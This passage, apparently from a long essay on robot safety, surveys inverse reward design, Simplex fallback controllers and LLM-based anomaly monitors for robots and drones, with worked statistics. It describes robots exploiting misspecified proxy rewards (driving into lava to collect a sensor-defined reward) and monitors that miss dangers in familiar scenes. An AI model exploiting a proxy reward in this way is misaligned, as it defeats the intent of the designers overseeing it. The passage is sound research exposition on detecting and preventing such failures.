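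One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A death counts even if the robotaxi was not at fault, because the national rate includes every death on the road. For example, the death of a drunk driver who hit a stationary Waymo would count.

The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. The release that caused the school-bus failures was current for 11 weeks. A fleet of today's size would cover roughly 47 million miles in that time, and driving that far without a death would show only that the rate was below about 6.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Releases share most of their code, so miles driven on earlier releases are still evidence, but the school-bus case shows that a change to one part of the program can break something that used to work.

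Eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes in October and November and injured nobody. For so few events, the rule of three slightly overstates the upper limit on the chance that any given entry injures someone. The exact calculation gives a limit of 24%. The true chance is probably much lower, but 11 harmless entries are too few to establish that.

The same arithmetic can help California decide when to lift its ban. If Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes once every 2 million freeway miles, the company would need about 6 million freeway miles without an entry to show at 95% confidence that a repair had reduced the rate at all. Engadget reports that Waymo may test on freeways outside California with human safety drivers. Two hundred cars each driving 300 miles a day would cover that distance in 100 days. Waymo could shorten this by sending the cars through roadworks, as long as it counted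 the closures they encountered and included many that its engineers had not chosen.

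## A robot that treats its objective as evidence of what was meant

Engineers often discover that a robot's objective is wrong only when the robot acts on it somewhere new. Until they rewrite it, the robot follows it as if it covered every situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that instead treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot assumes that the objective worked well in the places its designer had in mind, and works out which other objectives would have worked just as well there. If those objectives score a new situation differently, the written one is a poor guide to what she wanted, so the robot has a reason to avoid the situation or ask her.

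### Features and weights

The method uses an objective in the form of a weighted sum. A feature is something the robot can measure about a route, such as the number of steps or the number of grass cells it crosses. A weight is the number of points that each unit of a feature adds or takes away. If φ₁(ξ) to φₙ(ξ) are the features of a route ξ, the total reward for the route is

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

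or w · φ(ξ) for short. The hospital cart's objective had this form, with a weight of −1 for each second of delay and −1,000 for each contact.

The true weights would produce what the designer wants in every situation, and the proxy weights are the ones she wrote down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes the true reward as "too complex to codify exactly". It also assumes that, given what the designer wants, the proxy carries no further information about the environment the system will face. Inverse reward design adds that the designer writes the proxy for the one environment in which she trains and tests the robot.

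### Two routes to the target

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid that a simulated robot crosses to reach a target. The designer, Alice, writes weights for dirt and grass, the terrain she expects the robot to encounter, but the deployed robot also encounters lava.

Suppose that each step costs 1 point. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses 2 lava cells, while the detour takes 10 steps on dirt. Alice never thought about lava, so her proxy gives it a weight of 0. A robot that takes the proxy literally drives through the lava to save 4 points. But the weight she would have wanted might be 0, −10 or +5:

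| Weight of each lava cell | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| +5 | +4 | −10 |
| **Worst case** | **−26** | **−10** |
| **Average** | **−9.3** | **−10** |

A planner that guards against the worst case takes the detour, while one that averages the three weights, treating them as equally likely, scores the lava route slightly higher. Averaging gives the same result as planning with a single weight of about −1.7 per lava cell, so the uncertainty no longer affects the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning for this reason.

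### From the proxy back to the designer

The robot still needs a reason to consider all three lava weights possible. It gets one from a model of how designers choose. A designer is more likely to write a proxy if a robot that follows it behaves well in the training environment, as judged by the true weights:

P(p | w, M) = exp(β × w · φ(p)) / Z(w)

Here p stands for the proxy weights, w for the true weights and M for the training environment. φ(p) lists the feature totals that a robot following p would collect on average in M, so w · φ(p) is the true value of that behaviour to the designer. β measures her skill at choosing a proxy. At 0 she picks one at random, and at a high value she nearly always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w · φ(q)) over every proxy q she could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

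The robot has p and M and needs to infer w. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | p, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(p)) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the probability of w before the robot received the proxy, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose Alice's training map has a short route of 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, and a long route of 6 steps on dirt. She chooses between two weights for grass, 0 and −3, and writes −3, which sends the robot the long way round. A weight of 0 would have sent it across the grass. If β is 1 and both weights were equally likely beforehand, the robot calculates:

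| True weight of grass | Long route | Short route | Chance that Alice writes −3 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −10 | 98% | 89% |
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% | 11% |

Alice's choice is good evidence that she dislikes grass, but it is no evidence about lava. Neither training route crosses lava, so the scores are the same whether a lava cell is worth 0, −10 or +5, and each of those weights keeps the probability it had before. Trusting Alice more, by setting β to 3, raises the 89% to over 99% but leaves the probabilities for lava unchanged.

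Dividing by Z(w) matters because some candidate weights give every route a high score. If one set of weights gave 100 points for each completed trip, any proxy would score highly under it, and without the division the robot would assign that set a very high probability. The division cancels this bonus because every proxy gets the same 100 points.

Z(w) is also the hard part to compute. If Alice can set four weights to any whole number from −10 to 10, she has 194,481 possible proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up a sample of proxies, plus the candidate itself. The other adds up possible routes instead of proxies, which amounts to pretending that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces and inferring her weights from those.

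Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an objective from demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions may lead to the same best behaviour. In inverse reward design, the ambiguity is useful because it helps the robot recognise situations its instructions don't cover.

### Lava without a label

The experiments compared this method with a planner that followed the proxy literally, and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava.

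| Condition | What the robot can measure | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The lava indicator switches on for the first time |
| Reward hacking | Terrain indicators from two sensors | The sensors disagree about lava |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | Lava produces a different pattern of numbers |
| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into known terrains | Lava gets the label of a known terrain |

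In the reward-hacking condition, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The sensors always agreed in training, so a proxy that relied on either would have worked equally well. If Alice's proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as the target, a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive into the lava to collect the reward. A robot that uses inverse reward design also considers the possibility that she meant to reward what the other sensor detects, so it goes to a target that both sensors identify as one.

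The method reliably avoided lava in the side-effect condition and was much less likely to be misled by the false targets. But both conditions are unrealistically easy, because a designer who forgot about lava would be unlikely to have built an indicator for it. The harder conditions have no such indicator. In the version with raw observations, the researchers took 1,000 examples of the known terrains and fitted a formula that scored the target at about 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. The formula gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows it literally can end up entering the lava. The robot using inverse reward design still avoided lava, because formulas that penalised lava would have fitted the known terrains just as well.

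Both planners did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target. The literal planner had a good chance of finding at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled a target. Inverse reward design had to find weights that explained the behaviour produced by the classifier's labels, and also work out which of those weights were uncertain. This condition is the most relevant to many working robots, because they also sort objects into fixed categories before they plan. A planner that receives only the label has a harder task than the planners in the experiment, because it never gets the measurements that made the object look unusual.

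### Choices hidden in the worst case

Designers have to decide whether the robot should find the worst case for a whole route or for each step. Suppose that lava and mud are both new, and the robot considers two sets of weights: lava at −10 with mud at +5, or lava at +5 with mud at −10. A route that crosses one cell of each loses 5 points under either set, apart from the cost of the steps. If the planner takes the worst weight for each cell, the route loses 20. In preliminary tests, the per-step version was much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot considers only a limited number of sampled weight sets. To guard against both lava and mud, the per-step version needs one set that is bad for lava and another that is bad for mud, while the whole-route version needs a single set that is bad for both.

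The result also depends on the reference point. If the planner scores both Lavaland routes relative to the detour, the detour always scores 0 and the direct route can score as low as −16, so the robot takes the detour. If it scores them relative to the direct route, the direct route always scores 0 and the detour can score as low as −14, because lava might be worth +5. The robot then drives through the lava, even though the planner is meant to be cautious.

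The robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the reference point, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. Another option is the starting position, which encourages a very uncertain robot to stay where it is. Staying put is reasonable for a robot vacuum, but it would have the same drawbacks as waiting in a junction during the San Francisco blackout.

Designers also have to choose the range of weights the robot considers possible, before they know what new things it will encounter. Training provides no evidence about lava, so the robot's worst case for lava is the lowest weight in that range. If that weight is −10, the robot accepts a detour of up to 25 steps to avoid two lava cells. If it is −1,000, the robot accepts a detour of up to 2,005 steps.

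### Conditions for the method to work

The new thing has to look different in at least one feature. If the sensors miss it, as the hospital cart's scanner missed the patient, reasoning about objectives won't help. The robot also has to be able to represent the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the only features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would represent what Alice wants.

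The robot also needs an accurate record of its training environment and a way to plan in it. This is easy on a small grid but very hard for a driverless car whose engineers have used millions of miles of recordings, simulations and road tests. The car will be needlessly cautious in situations that the engineers carefully checked but the record leaves out, and overconfident in situations that the record includes but the engineers never examined.

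Finally, the designer's objective has to have been nearly right for the training environment. If it leaves out something that was present there, much as Uber's software made no provision for jaywalkers, inverse reward design treats the omission as a sign that she was satisfied with the robot's behaviour in training. The model allows for random mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that designers may also make systematic ones.

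Even if all these conditions hold, a cautious robot avoids everything with an uncertain value, including things its designer would have liked. Suppose the hospital cart meets something new on 5 of its 100 daily trips, usually something harmless like a Christmas tree. If each detour takes 3 minutes and one in a hundred prevents harm, the cart spends 5 hours on detours for each harm it prevents. That is little time to spend protecting a patient but a lot to spend protecting a dropped glove, and the cart cannot tell which it is protecting. If every route contains something new, the cart may not deliver the medicines at all.

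A monitor can detect an unfamiliar scene without reasoning about objectives. Inverse reward design also compares how badly each available action might turn out, which helps the robot choose what to do. But it wouldn't make the cart help the woman on the floor. Even if the cart had a button to call a nurse, the weight on calling could be positive or negative if it had never pressed the button in training. A worst-case planner would then avoid calling, and a penalty on side effects would also discourage it.

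### Asking about what training left open

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be key. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposed asking the designer to choose between objectives, and gave the example of software that buys flights. Its designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, weights for price and stopovers are enough to select the best flight, a $7 nonstop, so she forgets to add one for overnight flights. The software later buys her a cheaper overnight flight that she doesn't want.

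Her original objective showed which flight was best in training but not how she ranked the others, so the software offers her two objectives that ignore stopovers. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she chooses the second objective, which shows that she would pay more to avoid flying at night.

The software selects the question that it estimates will be most informative. The researchers tested it with simulated designers, using lists of 100 flights and a grid of 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five answers, even random questions with few options led to better choices in new environments than the original method did, and carefully selected questions led to better choices still.

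Asking worked for overnight flights because they were on the list in training. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature that was absent from training, such as lava. If no training route crosses lava, the robot cannot learn from Alice's answers about those routes how much she wants to avoid it.

Someone therefore has to put lava on the training map. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software that proposes new environments to the designer. The paper uses a simplified simulation of a car that has to move into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. After the designer sets the weights, the software searches for a layout that would reveal the most about what she wants, shows her how the car would behave there, and prompts her to revise the weights.

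Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution tried this over four rounds. Their cars had fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, on unseen layouts than when the software proposed random layouts or the most crowded ones. Some of the most revealing layouts looked easy. On one fairly empty road with two other vehicles, the car crashed. On other layouts, it narrowly missed something without breaking any of the seven rules the researchers used to count violations, so a search for rule violations would not have found those layouts.

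The software could move cars and cones, but it could not invent a flood or a police officer. He and Dragan say that the robot can still fail in unanticipated ways if the real world is drastically different from the environments available during development. A designer can add a feature later, and the software then recalculates what all her earlier objectives imply, but she first has to realise that the feature is missing.

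### One objective for each environment

Designers often find that changing a weight corrects the robot's behaviour in one place and spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate objective for each training environment. The robot then looks for weights that would explain all of them:

P(w | p₁ … p_N) ∝ P(w) × P(p₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(p_N | w, M_N)

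Here pᵢ is the proxy for environment Mᵢ, and N is the number of environments. The hospital cart's designer could decide how much room to give beds in one corridor and wheelchairs in another, without having to find weights that work in both.

The researchers compared writing a separate objective for each environment with writing a single objective for all of them. Thirty people set weights for a grid world, and 60 set weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing separate objectives took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% easier. It also reduced regret by 69.8% in environments the participants had not used. Regret is the difference between the robot's score and the best possible score, both measured by the true weights.

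These are large improvements, but the participants had an easier task than a real designer. The researchers showed them the route the robot should take, so they had to find weights that produced it but not decide what was desirable. In further tests, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features. With only two features, finding the right balance was easy with either method, and with all five, designers again had to consider everything at once.

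Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the possible weights, so their robot would have taken the direct route through the lava in the example above. Their method makes it easier to write an objective for things the designer has thought of, but if none of the environments contains lava, the separate objectives still contain no information about it.

### Learning about new features in use

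*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to the designer with cautious planning and continues both after deployment. The robot collects the environments it encounters into a batch, asks the designer about them and updates its estimates. While it waits for answers, cautious planning is supposed to keep it away from anything uncertain.

In a simulated 12-by-12 grid, Liampas's method found the true weights after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of the batches. It needed about 40 when each batch introduced new features. Each update used the answer to one question in one environment. In his test of the 2018 questioning method, which used a single environment, performance was close to the best possible after about 50 questions, but the method never fully recovered the weights. These results support asking the same question in several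 environments, although he used a simpler way of choosing questions than the best ones in the 2018 study.

The robot's list of features included the new ones from the start, with values of 0 until their batch arrived, so they were less unexpected than they sound. A real robot might have no feature for lava or a collapsed patient, and therefore no weight to learn for it. In addition, a program that had the true weights simulated the designer's answers.

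Real designers would find this much more demanding. They would have to answer each question separately for every environment in a batch, so five questions about five environments would require 25 answers. If many robots encountered something new at the same time, their questions could create a backlog like the one in San Francisco. The robots could be more cautious while they wait, but Liampas found that strong caution could make a robot stay in places it considered safe and ignore its goal, which he calls "blindness to success". The best of his simple planners took the average of the possible rewards and subtracted their variance, a measure of how widely they differ. Until the robot had nearly learned the true weights, this planner still earned much less than one that ignored risk.

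### A physical arm that explains what it is unsure of

All the experiments above took place in simulation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a physical Franka arm. People taught it to carry a coffee mug across a table by guiding it by hand. If somebody concentrates on keeping the mug upright, the arm may pass 10 centimetres from a laptop in one demonstration and 40 in the next. From these demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

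Features that people pay attention to tend to vary little between demonstrations. The method therefore looks for important features that vary a lot, and has the robot name them. It might say, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and ask for more demonstrations. It then treats the new demonstrations as stronger evidence about that distance and weaker evidence about everything else.

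Twelve people tried three versions on the physical arm. In one the robot named the feature, in another it showed them what it had learned so far, and in the third it asked for demonstrations without any guidance. The average reward, on a normalised scale, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned and by 0.018 without guidance. The improvement is small, and much of it came from the extra weighting. When the researchers applied that weighting in all three versions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Five participants preferred the explanations, five preferred to watch the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

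The study did not test unanticipated situations. The objects were fixed, the robot had a feature for each thing that mattered, and the researchers told participants about all four goals beforehand. In the trials with people, they made sure the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues leave environments in which objects appear, disappear or move during the task to future work. If a cat jumped onto the table, this robot would have no feature for it and so would not ask about it.

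## Monitors that detect unfamiliar scenes

A robot can detect that a cat on the table is unusual without a feature for cats. A runtime monitor can compare the current scene with scenes from earlier, uneventful days and raise an alarm if it finds no close match. The alarm is useful only if something dependable can then take control of the robot. Engineers had a design for this kind of takeover long before language models.

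### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It gives a robot two controllers and a program that switches between them. The advanced controller does the job well but is too complex to prove safe, often because it contains a trained network. The safety controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. In each control cycle, the switching program checks the advanced controller's next action and hands control to the safety controller if that action could lead to danger. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how the program hands control back once the robot is safe and stable.

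The safety controller can be very basic. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, it performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

To switch in time, the program must identify the states from which the safety controller can still save the robot, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states. Suppose the hospital cart is heading for a wall at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.75 metres to stop. If the program checks ten times a second, the cart covers another 0.15 metres between checks, so the program must switch when the wall is less than 0.9 metres away.

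On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the cart needs 1.5 metres to stop. A program that still assumes a dry floor would switch to the safety controller too late, and the cart would hit the wall at about 1 metre per second. Engineers can add a larger margin, but then the safety controller will often take over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that good switching depends on how well engineers have worked out the recoverable region.

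The original design also requires engineers to verify the safety controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this verification, which lets engineers use a trained network as the safety controller. But the safety guarantee is still lost if an operating system fault crashes the switching program, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out.

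All these calculations use quantities such as distance and speed. A drone may be able to land perfectly on a roof that is on fire, and nothing about its position or speed indicates the danger.

### From a camera image to an alarm

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) designed a monitor for this kind of danger in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. It combines a fast program with a slow one, so they named it AESOP, after the author of the fable of the tortoise and the hare.

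The fast program first runs an object detector, which lists what the camera picks up, such as "drone on the red box". The program inserts this list into a template that also describes the robot and its task. A language model then converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions.

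The monitor compares the new embedding with stored ones from times when the robot worked safely. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

s(e) = − max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

Here e is the embedding of the current scene and eᵢ is the embedding of stored scene *i*. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score depends only on the closest match. It is −1 for a perfect match and rises as the scene becomes less familiar. Most experiments used the five closest matches instead of one, which made the score less erratic when there were few stored scenes.

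The program also uses the stored scenes to set the threshold. It scores each scene against only the others, since every scene would match itself perfectly. It then chooses the threshold so that, for example, 95% of these scores fall at or below it.

Suppose that 95% of the hospital cart's stored scenes have a match with a similarity of at least 0.90. The threshold is then −0.90.

| New scene | Similarity to closest match | Score | Alarm |
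|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse walks beside a bed | 0.97 | −0.97 | No |
| A Christmas tree stands in the corridor | 0.86 | −0.86 | Yes |
| A patient lies on the floor | 0.83 | −0.83 | Yes |

This threshold also sets the false-alarm rate. If 5% of the ordinary stored scenes score above it, about 5% of ordinary new scenes will too.

### Keeping the exits open

The cart's monitor raises the same alarm for the tree and the patient. In AESOP, a larger language model then judges whether the oddity matters. It receives the scene description and the designers' list of prepared responses, reasons in words about which response fits, and picks one. It can let the robot carry on or send it to a recovery region, a place where the robot can safely stay, such as an open field for a drone.

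On the computer that Sinha and colleagues used for their physical drone, detecting objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds. The slow model ran in the cloud. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to produce its reasoning and answer, and GPT-4 took nearly 19. By then, a moving robot may no longer be able to act on the answer.

AESOP's planner therefore calculates several routes at once: one to the destination and escape routes to recovery regions. In normal flight, all the routes share the same first step, so taking it never cuts off the planned escape routes. After an alarm, the drone follows the opening stretch that the escape routes share, which lasts as long as the slow model might need to produce an answer. In practice, the drone usually slows down during this stretch, and when the answer arrives it either takes the chosen escape route or continues to its destination.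 The method applies the idea of recoverable states to several fallbacks at a time.

Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone reaches the chosen region within a fixed time, assuming that the planner's model of the drone's motion is accurate and that the answer arrives before a deadline. They set the deadline at 4.3 seconds because GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 95% of 500 queries within that time. Every reply during their flights met the deadline, but about one in 20 would miss it, and they left what the drone should do in that case to future work.

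### Results with the models of 2024

The researchers tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, on recreations of real mistakes by self-driving cars. In one, the car approached a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In another, it followed a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off.

| Method | Anomalies caught | Ordinary scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of text, Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 95% | 5% |
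| Embeddings of text, MPNet (110 million parameters) | 69% | 5% |
| Embeddings of the image, CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4, asked for an immediate answer from text | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, asked to reason about the image | 89% | 10% |
| SCOD, an earlier detector of unfamiliar data | 40% | 6% |

Mistral did better than the much larger GPT-4 models, perhaps partly because it had a record of what was normal for this car. However, the Mistral and MPNet results are based on scene descriptions that the researchers had corrected, while GPT-4 worked from the object detector's raw output. Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70% when it used the raw output. The detector had learned from real photographs, so it often described ordinary simulated stop signs as "an image of a stop sign", which was the anomaly the monitor was meant to detect.

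In a separate text-only test about an air taxi, the slow model had to distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 intervened for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a small model, intervened for 52% and 46%, little better than guessing.

The planner made the largest difference. Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. A planner that looked for an escape route only after the language model had answered reached the model's chosen region in 15% of flights. One that kept escape routes open but did not allow for the model's response time reached it in 23%. AESOP reached it in 100%, as the proof implies. These figures do not measure whether the model chose the right region.

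The physical drone had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied that box, the physical drone flew to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding area. A keyboard on the ground triggered an alarm, but the language model correctly let the drone land. These were demonstrations and did not provide a success rate.

These language models are all several generations old now, so their accuracy figures and response times are mainly of historical interest. The planner still has to allow for the wait whenever a model takes longer to answer than the robot can safely go without reacting to a hazard.

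### Thinking before the alarm

A robot can also do its slow reasoning in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does this, and reports tests on a drone and a walking robot. While conditions are still normal, one model searches camera images for places the robot could go in an emergency, such as empty flat roofs, which takes about 6 seconds. Another lists about ten broad types of danger, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", in 4 to 16 seconds. When a monitor raises an alarm, the software checks each part of the surroundings against these dangers in about a hundredth of a second and plans a route in a little over one second.

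The ten types of danger can cover scenes that nobody listed. A four-legged ANYmal robot explored a room under construction, where the software could tell an empty ladder from one with a person on it. With the best of three embedding models, the software recognised 82% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. With another, it recognised 51% of the dangerous scenes and flagged 18% of the safe ones. The best model for this robot was the worst of the three on a simulated boat, so a designer would struggle to choose one before collecting examples of danger. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked directly about each scene, recognised all the dangerous ones but flagged 30% of the safe ones and took almost 3 seconds.

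In simulation, FORTRESS found and followed a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. In the others, every roof had something dangerous on it. The results also depend on the monitor that raises the original alarm, which Ganai and colleagues did not test.

### Robot arms that fail at familiar jobs

Many newer robot arms use a learned policy, a network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images directly into movements. Some policies also follow spoken or written instructions. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such policies succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as an anomaly would therefore stop the arm far too often, but it would miss many failures if it never did so.

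*SAFE* describes a small detector that uses the policy's internal signals to recognise failures. It learns from successful and failed attempts at some tasks and is then tested on others. On unseen tasks in simulation, its best version scored 78 and the best competing method scored 74, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of failures from successes. The detector adds less than a thousandth of a second to each decision. In two examples from a physical arm, though, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or dropped the object.

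Failures are hard to collect if each one may break something. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that learns only from successes. It checks for unfamiliar images and for uncertainty in the policy's choice of movement, which it measures by having the policy generate many possible movements for the same image. The policy probably has a workable plan if these movements fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, but probably not if they scatter.

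Both systems set their thresholds with conformal prediction. For example, engineers might record 19 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the highest of all. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The chance that it ranks first and triggers a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%. Römer and colleagues had 10 runs for each of their two physical tasks, so the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee this way was 1 in 11.

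The rule for combining the two signals matters a great deal. These are FIPER's averages over five tasks, three of them simulated:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% into the run |
| Both signals are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal is high | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
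| Either signal is high | Set separately for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The first row is the main result, but its threshold doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, because each run is checked at many moments and can cross the threshold at any of them. The conformal band does have such a guarantee. The researchers set it for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but it flagged 16% of successful runs, probably because many test runs used different block sizes or starting positions from the runs used to set the threshold. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered scenes makes them more robust to such changes.

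### Warning times on physical robots

A policy can fail by moving erratically, or by stalling or drifting off course without erratic movement. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with a detector for each kind of failure. The first checks whether successive plans agree, and the second uses a video-capable language model to judge whether the task is progressing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the two detectors together identify 18% more failures than either does alone.

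Some of these checks are too slow to run on a working robot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares its two detectors with methods that generate 32 proposed movements at every step, and it had to run those methods on recordings instead. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain time by predicting the result of the robot's next action before the robot carries it out.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a test in which a robot packing reels acted on a monitor's alarms. The robot encountered 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 and completed 35 trials. There were no false alarms, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 7% per trial.

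*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports more mixed results. On a task with a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. But the operator usually stopped it about two seconds after the failure, so many alarms probably came at about the same time as the failure. In a task with two cups, the monitor caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first, because those attempts ended before the arm reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise. The paper's main monitors did not clearly beat chance on the physical robot.

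### Forty-five thousand alarms a day

A false-alarm rate that looks excellent in a laboratory can be unworkable across a fleet of robots. As an invented example, suppose a company has 4,500 robots, about as many as Waymo has cars, and each robot's monitor checks 1,000 scenes a day. Suppose also that one scene in 100,000 is dangerous and that the monitors detect 90% of those. The fleet then encounters 45 dangerous scenes a day, and the monitors detect about 40 of them.

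| False-alarm rate | False alarms per robot per day | False alarms in the fleet per day | False alarms for each danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 225,000 | About 5,600 |
| 1% | 10 | 45,000 | About 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4,500 | About 110 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 450 | About 11 |

At 1%, spending one minute on each alarm would take 750 hours a day, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. Remote assistants would fall behind every day, as Waymo's did during the blackout. They would also see so few real dangers that they might start dismissing alarms without looking.

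A language model can do most of this sorting. If it performed as GPT-4 did in the air-taxi test, it would cut the 45,000 false alarms to 4,500 but also dismiss 4 or 5 of the 40 real dangers. This is a good trade-off if people then check the remaining alarms properly.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what the robot does while it waits. If a drone slows down for 3 seconds at each alarm, ten false alarms a day take up only half a minute, but a car that brakes hard ten times a day might cause a crash. To reduce false alarms, designers can require the score to stay high for a while before the alarm sounds, much as Uber delayed its braking. Römer and colleagues found that judging each moment separately flagged most successful runs, while adding up the scores over a short window greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

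The false-alarm rate won't stay constant either. In CARLA, Sinha and colleagues removed every route where anomalies later appeared from the stored scenes, so that the car was driving somewhere new. The share of ordinary scenes flagged rose from 5% to 19% with Mistral and from 5% to 57% with CLIP, which also reacts to how a street looks. A company expanding to a new city could expect a similar jump on its first day there. Sinha and colleagues suggest having the monitor learn from the slow model's classifications, so that a harmless oddity triggers only one query. But if the slow model wrongly classifies a danger as harmless, the monitor will treat it as normal.

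### Danger in a familiar scene

Some of the worst failures happen in familiar scenes, which these monitors would not flag. Jaywalkers were a routine sight on Uber's test drives, so a monitor of this type would probably have found a close match for Elaine Herzberg and raised no alarm. It would probably also have raised no alarm for the school buses that Waymo's cars recognised and then passed.

The monitor also depends on the robot's sensors. The hospital cart's scanner scans above the patient on the floor, so the monitor would receive data showing an empty corridor and would not flag it, because that is the scene most familiar to it.

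A Simplex-style check can cover part of this gap because it works the same way whether or not a scene is familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a system that calculates which states a robot could reach in the next moments and switches to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. Such a check could have responded to Herzberg's path across the road, provided that the software tracked her properly. It would not help with a burning roof, so a robot that faces both kinds of danger also needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes.

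Even a correct alarm may come when the robot has no good action available. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that predicting failure is not enough and measures whether intervening would help. It returns the robot to a saved state, tries different interventions from there, and compares how each one has turned out by the time the task is finished. An alarm that comes after the robot has dropped a cup would do badly on this test, even if it was accurate.

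AESOP's language model is also limited to the responses the designers listed. If that list doesn't include calling a nurse, the model can stop the hospital cart beside the patient but cannot get her help.

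## Language models and written rules as a source of broader values

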